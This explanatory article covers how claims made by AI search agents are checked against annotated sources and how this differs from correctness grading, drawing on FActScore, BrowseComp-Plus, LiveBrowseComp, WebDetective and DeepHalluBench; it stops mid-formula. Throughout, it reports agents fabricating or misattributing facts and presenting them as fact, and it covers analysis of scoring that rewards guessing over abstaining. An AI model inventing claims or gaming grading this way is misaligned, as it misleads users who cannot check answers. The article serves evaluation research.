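# Checking the claims of AI search agents against annotated sources, and how this differs from grading answers as correct

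## What a search agent returns and how its claims are checked

A search agent is an AI system that searches and reads documents over several steps and then writes an answer. The documents may be web pages, database records or stored conversations, and the answer may be one name or a report of many pages. Companies sell the report-writing kind under names such as "deep research". Many statements in the answers do not come from anything the agent read. Alongside sound statements, an answer can contain invented facts, events credited to the wrong person, or facts about a different person with the same name.

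Researchers find these errors by splitting the answer into claims, which are single statements that can each be checked separately. They compare each claim with an annotated source, a document marked in advance as containing the facts the answer should rest on. Most evaluations of search agents use a simpler method called correctness grading, which compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and ignores the rest of the text and what supports it. An answer that includes the fact the user wanted can therefore pass even if other statements in it are invented.

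### How the agent works, and where false claims get in

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent with only three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract (a snippet). A fetch opens one address and returns the text of the page. The agent adds everything it retrieves to a running history, which the language model uses to choose its next action. After the stop action, the model writes the answer. Most systems add a planning stage before this loop, in which the model breaks the request into smaller tasks, and some add a review stage at the end.

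If the model misreads the request when planning, it searches for the wrong thing, and careful reading afterwards does not correct the mistake. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of systems built from several cooperating agents in which 44.2% of failures came from faulty specifications, misread tasks or a bad division of the work.

Retrieval systems often rank texts by similarity of topic. As Rasheed and colleagues point out, a query about treatment X reducing symptom Y therefore brings up papers on X and Y whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. An agent can also settle on the wrong candidate early. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about a person who took a coordinator's job in 2012, released a first single between 2010 and 2015 and has a child born in the United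 States. The right answer is the Kenyan actor Nicholas Munene Mutuma, but the agent's queries focus on actresses from the Philippines, and one output claims that a Filipino singer fits every clue. Nothing the agent had found supported two of the four statements in her favour.

Reading failures are harder to notice. An agent may rely on snippets without opening the page, open the page without using the relevant passage, or stop too soon. When Yu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 100 tasks from a Chinese search benchmark, stopping too soon was the main failure in 75 of them; with another model, MiroThinker-30B, it was the main failure in one. Stopping early doesn't always produce a false claim, but it leaves gaps in the evidence that the model may fill with unsupported claims when it writes.

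Long runs also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Yen and colleagues' system therefore condenses the whole history into a summary every 50 turns and continues from the summary, so a fact garbled in the summary stays garbled for every later step. More generally, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that hallucinations, the field's word for content a model makes up, can arise at any stage of an agent's work and build up over many steps before anything reaches the user.

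If the user wants a table with a figure for every year and the agent found only half of them, the model may fill in the rest from what it learned in training when it writes the report. Yu and colleagues looked for unsupported material of this kind in 100 reports from each of two systems, using GPT-5 as the judge (the language model that gives the verdicts). It flagged 25 reports from Open Deep Research and 80 from Step Deep Research. The two systems' scores for overall report quality, 0.536 and 0.480, differed far less. A reviewing agent might catch some of this material, but Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewers often work from the same record as the writer, so they end up checking whether the draft is consistent with itself.

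### The checking procedure

Most of the method for checking such text from outside comes from two earlier projects. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labeled each claim by whether Wikipedia supported it, refuted it, or had too little information to settle it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to long texts by language models and introduced claim-by-claim scoring of them. The procedure has five steps.

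1. Split the answer into claims. Whole sentences are too coarse: in ChatGPT's biographies Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A verdict of "partly supported" would leave each annotator to decide how much is enough.

2. Fix the evidence scope, meaning the set of documents against which to check the claim. It may be the page that the answer cites, everything the agent retrieved, or the whole web. The choice can change the verdict. If the cited page does not support a claim but another retrieved page does, the error is a miscitation, which some papers call misattribution; *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) finds these by checking the cited documents first and then all the retrieved ones.

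3. Find the relevant passage. Yen and colleagues go through every search result and page that the agent received, and accept a claim as soon as one of them supports it. On a strict reading of that rule, a claim that follows only from two pages taken together fails.

4. Give a verdict. A claim is supported if the evidence scope states it, contradicted if the evidence scope states the opposite, and unverifiable if it settles neither. A person or a judge can decide this directly. Some checkers go by way of a verification question instead: they turn the claim, or a fact in the source, into a question, and see whether the answer and the source agree on it.

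5. Count. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are supported. Recall is the share of the facts in the annotated source that the answer contains. The hallucination rate is, in the plainest case, the share of checked claims that the checker counts as hallucinated.

These steps all require judgment. Thorne and colleagues measured the agreement between their annotators at 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Their best automatic system in 2018 chose the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. So a checker can also be right for the wrong reason. One way to test a checker is to plant false claims and see whether it finds them.

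FActScore measures precision as the fraction of a text's atomic facts (Min and colleagues' term for claims) that a chosen source supports. A model's score is the average over all the texts it wrote, excluding abstentions, where the model states that it could not find the answer. The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

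Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, so Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, the only one with a search engine, 71.5%. These systems are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The more informative result is that PerplexityAI fell so far short of 100% even though it could have copied the right Wikipedia page.

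Weighting every claim equally is more questionable than people usually assume, because a wrong middle initial then counts as much as an invented criminal conviction.

### True, supported and complete

Checkers often conflate whether the final answer is right, whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether the answer leaves anything out. Correctness grading measures the first, precision the second, and recall the third, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. At least one current benchmark combines two of these checks. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists among its companion evaluations, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every grading criterion.

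Support also differs from truth. A claim can have either without the other:

| | The evidence scope supports the claim | The evidence scope does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The agent read a correct fact and reported it | The model supplied a correct fact from its training, or from a document outside the scope |
| **The claim is false** | The agent copied a source that is wrong or out of date | The model invented the fact, or attached it to the wrong person |

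If a staff page still lists someone two years after she left, the claim that she works there is supported by the page but false. In an example from the FActScore data, Wikipedia's text said the film *Kick* had won the producer Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. It cited a news article that did not support this, and a table showed only one award. PerplexityAI repeated the claim that there were several. The annotators marked this as an error, but a checker who read only the sentence in Wikipedia's text would have accepted it.

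The other mismatch, a claim that is true but unsupported, is often harmless. But the reader of the answer can't tell it from an invented claim, since neither can be traced to a document. A checker who has only the evidence scope can tell whether a claim is supported (the table's columns) but needs outside knowledge to tell whether it is true (the rows).

"Missing" also has two meanings here, and they call for opposite treatment. A fact that is in the annotated source but absent from the answer is an omission, and it counts against the answer. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England, which says that she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it, though she became queen. Every statement in it may be accurate, so its precision is high, but the omission would puzzle a reader.

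A claim in the answer may be missing from the source because the source is incomplete. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims by cause, and in 23.3% of them the annotators had inferred that the claim was wrong because the page didn't mention it. One claim put the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention her. The inference is reasonable in this case, since film pages tend to list their casts. Another claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. His page didn't mention any donations, but that is weak evidence that he made none.

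In a further 10% of cases the annotators were wrong, usually because the fact was not on the subject's own page. For instance, Zamfir Arbore had worked for the Romanian newspaper *Românul*, and the newspaper's page said so but his own did not. The annotators had in effect checked one article instead of all of Wikipedia.

Some benchmarks group claims that the source refutes with claims it leaves undecided. *TRUE* (2022) reuses the FEVER claims, labelling the supported ones consistent with the source and all others inconsistent. This is convenient for scoring and sensible for testing whether a text stays within its source, but it is a poor guide to how much a system invents.

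### A worked profile

In an invented case, a user asks a search agent where the hydrologist Ilse Varnholt works now. The agent replies with a short profile containing ten claims. The annotated source is a biography of her in which annotators have marked eight facts.

| Claim in the profile | What the annotated source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She works at the Lowmark Water Institute | The same | Supported |
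| She joined it in 2019 | The same | Supported |
| She was born in Bremen | The same | Supported |
| She studies how groundwater refills | The same | Supported |
| She led the Tarrow river survey | The same, full time from 2015 to 2017 | Supported |
| She wrote a textbook on aquifers | The same | Supported |
| She ran a dam project in Peru from 2015 to 2017 | The Tarrow survey took all her time in those years | Contradicted |
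| She won the Hallin Medal | Her colleague Jonas Reth won it | Contradicted |
| Her doctorate is from Leeds | Her doctorate is from Graz | Contradicted |
| She taught a summer course in Lisbon in 2022 | Nothing | Unverifiable |

The profile leaves out two of the eight facts: the doctorate from Graz and a seat on a national flood commission.

The three contradicted claims are wrong in different ways. The Peruvian project is a fabrication, a claim presented as fact that nothing in the evidence scope supports. The medal is a misattributed experience, a real event, job or act that the answer credits to the wrong person. The doctorate is a wrong-entity claim, which is true of a different person, organisation or thing. Here it is true of a chemist in Leeds who is also called Ilse Varnholt. An agent that confuses two people more thoroughly can merge them into one biography. The claim about teaching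 the course in Lisbon is true, and a page outside the evidence scope confirms it.

The correctness grade is 1 of 1, because the user asked only for her employer and the agent got it right. Precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/8. The hallucination rate is 3/10 if the checker sets the Lisbon course aside as unverifiable, and 4/10 if every unsupported claim counts as hallucinated. A checker could defend the higher rate because the Lisbon course exactly meets the definition of a fabrication, or the lower rate because the claim is true.

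Both positions are defensible, but the lenient rate depends on how much the source contains. If the biography omitted the dates of the Tarrow survey, nothing in it would contradict the claim about the Peruvian project. That claim would become unverifiable, and the lenient rate would drop from 3/10 to 2/10 even though the profile had not changed. The strict rate would stay at 4/10. When a source has little detail, the lenient count therefore makes an agent look more accurate, while the strict count treats true claims the agent found elsewhere as errors.

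The doctorate counts as both a false claim and an omission, because the agent gave the wrong degree instead of the right one. Whether the omissions matter depends on the request. If the agent had replied with only the name of the institute, its precision would have been 1/1 and its recall 1/8, and the user would have had no reason to complain. Recall is a fair measure when the user asks for a profile, but for a question about one fact it mostly measures how short the answer is.

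### One name for several rates

Published hallucination rates differ in more than how they treat unverifiable claims. Subtracting precision from 100% doesn't always give the hallucination rate, because the remainder can include irrelevant claims. PerplexityAI's FActScore of 71.5% leaves 28.5 points. Annotators labeled claims irrelevant to the request separately, and the published percentages add up only if those claims count in the denominator. About 16 of the 28.5 points are therefore irrelevant claims, and about 12 are unsupported ones.

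The error rate also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. Counted by answers, the rate in the Varnholt case would be 1 of 1. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering four older models, gives both the share of incorrect claims and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. The model o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). It also gave more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8), and longer answers have more room for error.

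Other studies check only some answers. Yen and colleagues report the average share of unsupported claims only for runs that gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Their own system averaged 19.0%, the lowest of the four they compared. It answered 56.0% of the questions correctly and abstained on 27.7%, so the 19.0% is an average over about one run in six. The measure leaves out unsupported claims in the explanation of a right answer, and it would have left out the Varnholt profile.

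Artificial Analysis uses yet another denominator in its test of factual recall, where models answer short questions and may decline. Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If a later version also answers 20 of those 30 correctly, its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, even though it still gets 10 wrong.

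## What correctness grading misses: right answers without evidence and wrong answers without invention

Correctness grading works best on questions with one short answer. The best-known set of such questions for search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025 and which contains 1,266 questions. Its question writers looked for facts that are hard to find but easy to verify. They also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

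A judge marks each final answer right or wrong, and the agent states its confidence in that answer as a percentage. Researchers compare the two to measure calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Correctness grading takes little work, since each question needs one comparison, and it is close to objective, since a name usually either matches or doesn't. The grade also doesn't depend on which page the agent cited, which is fair when several pages state the same fact. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions about Korea, keeps this design and requires each question to have a single short answer that stays the same over time. Running the agents is the expensive part, so *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses only 120 of the BrowseComp questions, a number academic labs can afford to run.

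But a grade that ignores the pages can't separate an agent that found the answer from one that remembered or guessed it.

### Adding the supporting documents

BrowseComp stores the answer to each question but not the pages that support it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) added these pages in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked it to find a page supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passage that justified each clue and searched for more evidence where o3's pages were not enough. After this check, 830 questions remained, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. Agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which contains both the evidence and pages on related subjects.

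With these annotated sources, researchers can check how much of the evidence an agent retrieved and whether the pages it cites belong to that evidence. Graded only on correctness, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were nearly tied, at 36.1% and 35.4% with the same search tool, but Opus 4 retrieved 50.8% of the evidence documents and GPT-4.1 only 36.9%. The model o3 answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 (63.5% against 70.1%), but 91.8% of its citations pointed to evidence documents, against 83.4% for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, included citations in about nine out of ten answers, but only a fifth of those citations pointed to the evidence.

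The documents also help separate bad searching from bad reading. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. When it had to search for the evidence itself, it answered 14.6% correctly with a keyword search tool and 35.4% with a stronger one. Most of its wrong answers therefore came from poor searching, although being given the evidence also meant it had no distracting pages to read.

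These measures have gaps. A citation counts as accurate if the page is on the list for that question, even if the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A page that supports the answer counts against the agent if the annotators never labelled it. Because o3 did the first search, the remaining questions are probably skewed towards those whose evidence a model can find.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *CORE* (2026), from November, tests agents on all 830 questions and on a second version that uses a general web collection of 553 million documents. The second version keeps only the questions for which that collection supports every step of the reasoning.

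### Right answers from memory

A fixed set of questions gets easier as models learn more in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured this effect by taking away the search tools. Without them, MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four tries. With tools it solved 73.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them. The two agents have similar scores with tools, but search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

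In the same study, more than half of the search queries from every model tested were built on something that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a search result, so the agents were largely guessing and then looking for confirmation.

That isn't wrong in itself. If an agent suspects a name and then finds a page that confirms it, the claim is supported. But the agent may never confirm it. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

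A further experiment removed all the evidence documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection but left the search tool working. Six models averaged 6.2% in this setup, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools at all. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this drop as a fault, arguing that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing.

Correctness grading gives zero to an agent that drops a remembered answer because it can't find support, and then abstains. It also gives zero to an agent that replaces its remembered answer with a wrong name from an irrelevant page. A strict checker of evidence would want only the first behavior, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

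*LiveBrowseComp* is designed to test agents on questions they can't answer from memory. Each of its 335 new questions depends on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The questions draw on six databases of recent events, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Filters remove widely reported events and answers that might still change. Checkers then look for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discard the question if they find enough of them. They also discard any question that one of three people solves within 30 minutes.

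The answer can be an old fact, as long as finding it requires a new one. The answer to one question is the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool (2020), but identifying the flaw requires comparing its severity score with that of another flaw, disclosed in 2026.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four tries, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its detailed scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

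Harder questions are an unlikely explanation. People who had not seen either set solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. But agents and people may find different things hard, so these results don't rule out that explanation.

The earlier right answers are still right, but a BrowseComp score reflects both what a model knows and what it can find, in proportions that differ between models. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the eleven models on BrowseComp but lost only 13.8 points on the new questions, where it overtook GLM 5.1, the leading open-weight model on BrowseComp. Someone using BrowseComp scores to choose between the two for research on recent or obscure topics would have picked the wrong one. The new questions will also become a weaker test of search, because models trained after their publication may have read the pages they depend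 on.

### Evidence found but not used

An agent can answer correctly without evidence, for example from memory. It can also gather all the evidence it needs and still answer wrongly. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark designed to distinguish these cases. Agents answer its 200 questions by browsing a controlled copy of Wikipedia.

WebDetective's questions contain few clues. One asks, for example, who the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes is. BrowseComp lists attributes of its target, so an agent can filter candidates until one fits. In WebDetective, the controlled copy hides each name in the chain of evidence until the agent has visited the page before it. The agent must go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham. The conclusion also assumes that the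 brothers have the same father. Because the researchers know the chain, they can see how far along it each agent got.

The evaluation has separate scores for search, use of knowledge, and refusal. An agent has sufficient knowledge for a question if the pages it visited, together with facts it can recall when asked directly, cover the whole chain, or if a judge can answer the question from those pages alone. The search score also gives credit for right answers that the agent reached by a shorter route. The knowledge-use score measures how well the agent uses sufficient knowledge, and the refusal score measures how well it refuses when its knowledge is insufficient. The refusal score combines the share of insufficient-knowledge cases in which the agent declined with the share of its refusals that were justified, so an agent can't score high by refusing everything.

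| Model | Search score | Right answers | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 78.0% | 56.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 77.5% | 50.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.0% | 21.5% | 6.6% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 57.5% | 13.5% | 54.0% |

GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 158 of the 200 questions but answered 101 correctly, so it failed on at least 57 questions despite having the knowledge it needed. Qwen3-235B searched nearly as well as the leaders but got less than half as many answers right. GPT-5 and Grok-4 had identical accuracy, but Grok-4 was much better at recognising when it lacked the knowledge to answer. Correctness grading doesn't measure this difference, which gives users who can't check the answers good reason to prefer Grok-4.

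Some of GPT-OSS-120B's right answers lacked evidence. It had sufficient knowledge for 32 questions but answered 48 correctly, so at least 16 of its right answers came from guesses or from memories that direct questioning failed to bring out.

"Sufficient knowledge" is a looser standard than the support a claim checker requires, because it counts what the model remembers. An agent can meet this standard even when no document supports some of its claims. The models were also from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

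Song and colleagues also built an agent that must break each proposed answer into claims and link every claim to a stored piece of evidence, which a second model then checks. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, this raised right answers from 20.0% to 25.0%. The agent got no better at admitting that it had failed, as its refusal score fell slightly from 18.8% to 18.0%.

### Grading longer answers

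*Mind2Web 2* (2025) was an early attempt to make citations part of the grade. It argues that tests like BrowseComp are easy to grade because their questions are less like those people really ask, which often have no fixed answer. One of its 130 tasks is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. An answer that exceeds the budget scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of the five pieces that pass every check, including whether the cited page supports the details. An agent can therefore lose all credit for a piece when a true statement about it lacks a working citation.

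The best of ten systems, OpenAI Deep Research, fully completed 28% of the tasks, while people completed 54% of a sample of 30. The systems date from April to June 2025, so the figures are now out of date.

For that sample, annotators also recorded which of seven kinds of error appeared in each answer. The error rates are shares of tasks, not of claims. Several of the errors involve invention. Asked for an Amazon purchase link, Hugging Face's open-source agent made one up without visiting Amazon. OpenAI's Operator, which controls a browser, opened the correct page for a fellowship but then gave an address for it that was wrong by a few words. Another kind of error is when the agent says it couldn't find the information. Such an answer fails the task but invents nothing, so a hallucination rate that includes it measures more than invention.

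### Wrong answers that invent nothing

Many published hallucination rates don't separate wrong answers from fabricated ones. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate for factual recall, for example, counts every incorrect answer. But an agent can be wrong without fabricating anything, because it copied an outdated page, misread a date, or offered a guess and labelled it as one. Automatic labelling can also mislabel right answers as hallucinations.

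Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured that distortion in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They had three small language models answer 300 questions from three standard collections, then labelled all 900 answers by hand. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The study compares two rules for deciding whether an answer is hallucinated. Under the first, an answer is hallucinated if any claim in it doesn't follow from the reference answer. Under the second, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is false. The rules give different results when a correct answer adds something true that doesn't follow from the reference. For example, if the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies that the capital is Canberra,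 founded in 1913, the date makes the answer hallucinated under the first rule but not the second.

The human labels follow the truth rule. By that standard, 401 answers were hallucinated and 499 were sound. Seven judges then labelled the same answers, using one prompt based on the support rule and another based on the truth rule. The table shows the results for four of the judges, added up over the three answering models.

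| Judge | Support rule: sound answers flagged | Support rule: hallucinated answers missed | Truth rule: sound answers flagged | Truth rule: hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the support rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the sound answers. Changing the prompt lowered that to 15%, but the model then missed 43 more hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much the same under both prompts, which suggests that it applied the first one more loosely than GPT-5.4 did. So a judge's strength doesn't determine which rule it will apply. With the truth rule, Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, missed most of the hallucinations.

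True additions seem to cause much of the over-flagging. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers and had them judged again under the support rule, the share of sound answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A separate control with GPT-5-mini showed that the gain came from the rule, not from the second prompt's longer wording.

Valjakka and colleagues accept the support rule for tasks in which a text should stay within its source, and a search agent's report is often such a task. The mistake is to apply the rule with a reference answer as the only evidence. A reference answer in BrowseComp is a few words long, so almost everything else in an agent's reply would count as unsupported.

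However, neither rule separates an invention from an ordinary mistake. Both count any answer that contradicts the reference as hallucinated, whatever caused the error and however tentatively the model put it. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for detecting hallucinations in Arabic, and one of its two datasets does make this distinction. Annotators for that dataset labelled 14,059 answers from 17 models. They marked an unsupported or made-up claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but marked a wrong answer as only an error if it came with hesitation or an admission of not knowing.

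Suppose an agent writes that Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist from the previous section, works at a university in Graz. That is a hallucination under this rule. If the agent instead writes that she may work there but that it found no page to confirm it, the answer is still wrong and gets no credit from a correctness grader. But it is not a hallucination, because it warns the reader which claim to check.

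Annotators applied the rule very consistently, with agreement of at least 0.94 for every model. But the rule depends on wording, so a model could avoid the label by adding "possibly" to every sentence. A hedge is therefore informative only if hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest.

The competition's other dataset uses a different rule: one incorrect claim makes the whole answer hallucinated, even if the main answer is right. The organisers mixed the two datasets for training. On the task with unseen questions, the winning system scored 94.1 on the mixed development data and 77.2 on test data from the first dataset alone, where chance would give 50. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions. The change of rule may explain part of it, since a detector that has learned to flag every error will also flag hedged errors.

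A sample from the competition shows that an answer can give the right year and still mislead. The question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but according to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945. A model replied "In the year 1945". A grader that checked only the year would have passed this answer, but the annotators marked it as hallucinated, presumably because it accepted the false premise that he graduated from Cairo University.

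### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Correctness grading also favors guessing over abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, an agent whose best guess has a probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, and it raises the score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

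Now let a wrong answer cost k points. The expected score of a guess becomes

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k.

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. For a threshold of t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

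Suppose an agent is given 100 questions like those in BrowseComp. It finds good evidence for 60 of them and gets 57 of those right. Its search fails on the other 40, and its best guess on each has a 10% chance of being right. One version of the agent guesses on those 40, and another abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
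| Always guesses | 61 | 39 | 0 | 61 | 22 | −56 |
| Abstains when the search fails | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 48 |

The guesser ranks first on accuracy by 4 points, but it also gives 36 more wrong answers, which look the same to the user as right ones. A penalty of more than a ninth of a point per wrong answer reverses the order, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right breaks even at k = 1/9.

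Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, a grade of right or wrong rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. They found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that separate hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses, and that the scoring of the main tests should change. DeepHalluBench, a benchmark for research reports, makes abstention count in another way, by including questions that have no answer.

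The derivation proves which strategy scores best, but not that models follow that strategy. It also doesn't prove that training for such tests makes hallucinations persist, though this is plausible. If it does, we would expect very low refusal scores like those of o3-Pro and GPT-5 on WebDetective, but those scores could have other causes.

### Objections to penalties

The size of the penalty is hard to justify. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, and Kalai and colleagues admit that matching the penalty to real harm is impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. BrowseComp answers are easy to verify by design, so a careful user may lose only a few minutes to a wrong one, which is a reason to keep k small. Changing the penalty can also change how agents rank. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question,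 so that an agent can adapt to it and even an arbitrary threshold is fair. Some national exams already state their penalties in the instructions.

A stated threshold helps only if the agent can estimate its own chances. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests, GPT-5's calibration error was 9% with the better search tool, but GPT-4.1's was 55%. An agent as badly calibrated as GPT-4.1 can't follow an instruction to answer only when it is 75% sure. Its penalised score would reflect poor calibration as well as poor searching, and a reader couldn't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

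Penalties can also make agents decline too many questions. With k = 3, the guesser in the example gives 61 right answers but scores −56, which is worse than the 0 an agent gets for answering nothing. Some users would rather have those 61 answers and check them. Song and colleagues estimate that better-judged refusals lower the strongest models' accuracy on WebDetective by about 5 to 6 points. Doubao-1.6-Flash, which had the best refusal score, answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly.

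The penalty also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge marks a right answer wrong, the agent loses 1 point under plain accuracy but 4 points with k = 3, because it loses the point it earned and takes the 3-point penalty. Three outcomes are still a crude scale, since a date that is one year off is penalized as much as an invented person, and partial or hedged answers have no category of their own.

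A penalty does not close the largest gap in correctness grading, because it applies only to the final answer. The profile of Ilse Varnholt contains three false claims but would still earn the full point at any value of k.

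## Research reports checked against everything the agent retrieved

To check the rest of an answer, a grader needs to know which sources should support it. Nobody has prepared an annotated source for a long research report on a new question, so the grader uses the documents that the agent retrieved instead. Yuhao Zhan and colleagues do this with DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 queries that they published in January 2026 in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* and later revised. They check the final report and also the plans and notes that the agent wrote before it.

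The paper describes a run as a loop in which the agent plans, searches, and summarises what it found. The last summary is the report. Errors fall into four types, abbreviated PING.

| Error type | What goes wrong | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | The agent plans a step on the basis of something it made up earlier | Share of all planned actions |
| Intent | The agent ignores one of the user's conditions, or takes a step that doesn't serve the request | Share of conditions ignored, plus share of actions off course |
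| Noise-induced | The agent retrieved useful evidence but didn't use it | Penalty as a fraction of the worst possible one |
| Grounding | The cited documents, or all the documents, fail to support a claim | Share of all claims |

Only the grounding score is a hallucination rate in the usual sense. An agent that looks for any job when the user asked for a full-time one has failed to follow instructions, but it may not have stated anything false.

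### Rebuilding a run

Five of the six agents tested are commercial products that offered no affordable way to log a run, so the researchers saved the web pages where each product displays its progress. Parsers and a language model sorted the text into plans, searches and summaries, and the researchers compared the result with the original page. The record can contain only what the company chooses to display. If an agent read a document that its interface didn't list, a claim supported by that document will look invented.

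A language model then splits the record into small units. It breaks the request into sub-queries with one condition each, plans into single actions, and summaries into claims that keep their citations. For example, a sentence that says Meta has jobs in Menlo Park and Seattle becomes two claims. A second pass repairs units that are still compound or contain an unexplained "it" or "they". Twenty runs that people later audited averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims each.

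The splitting instructions also exclude opinions and any statement with a word such as "may" or "likely". The checker tests a statement that a method improved performance by 15%, but not one that the method "likely" did so, which means that invented claims aren't counted if the agent hedges them.

### Two rounds of checking

In the first round, the checker tests each claim in the report against the documents it cites, and each claim in the agent's notes against everything the agent retrieved. It cuts the documents into passages of 15 sentences and picks the five that best match the claim. A small model then reads these passages, having been trained to recognise whether one text implies another. If it is more than 99% confident that one of them supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges it. Using five passages takes less computation than reading the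 cited work in full, as some other checks do, but it can miss support elsewhere in the documents.

If a claim fails the check against its citation, the checker searches all the retrieved documents in a second round. The error is a miscitation if one of them supports the claim and a fabrication if none does.

The agent's notes need a different check because they can include judgments that aren't found on any web page, such as that reviewing a poet's bibliography is a sensible next step. When a note fails the check against retrieved pages, the judge compares it with up to ten similar claims that have already passed, and accepts it if it follows from them or is common knowledge. Otherwise, the note counts as a fabrication.

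The grounding score is

(fabricated claims + miscited claims) / all claims,

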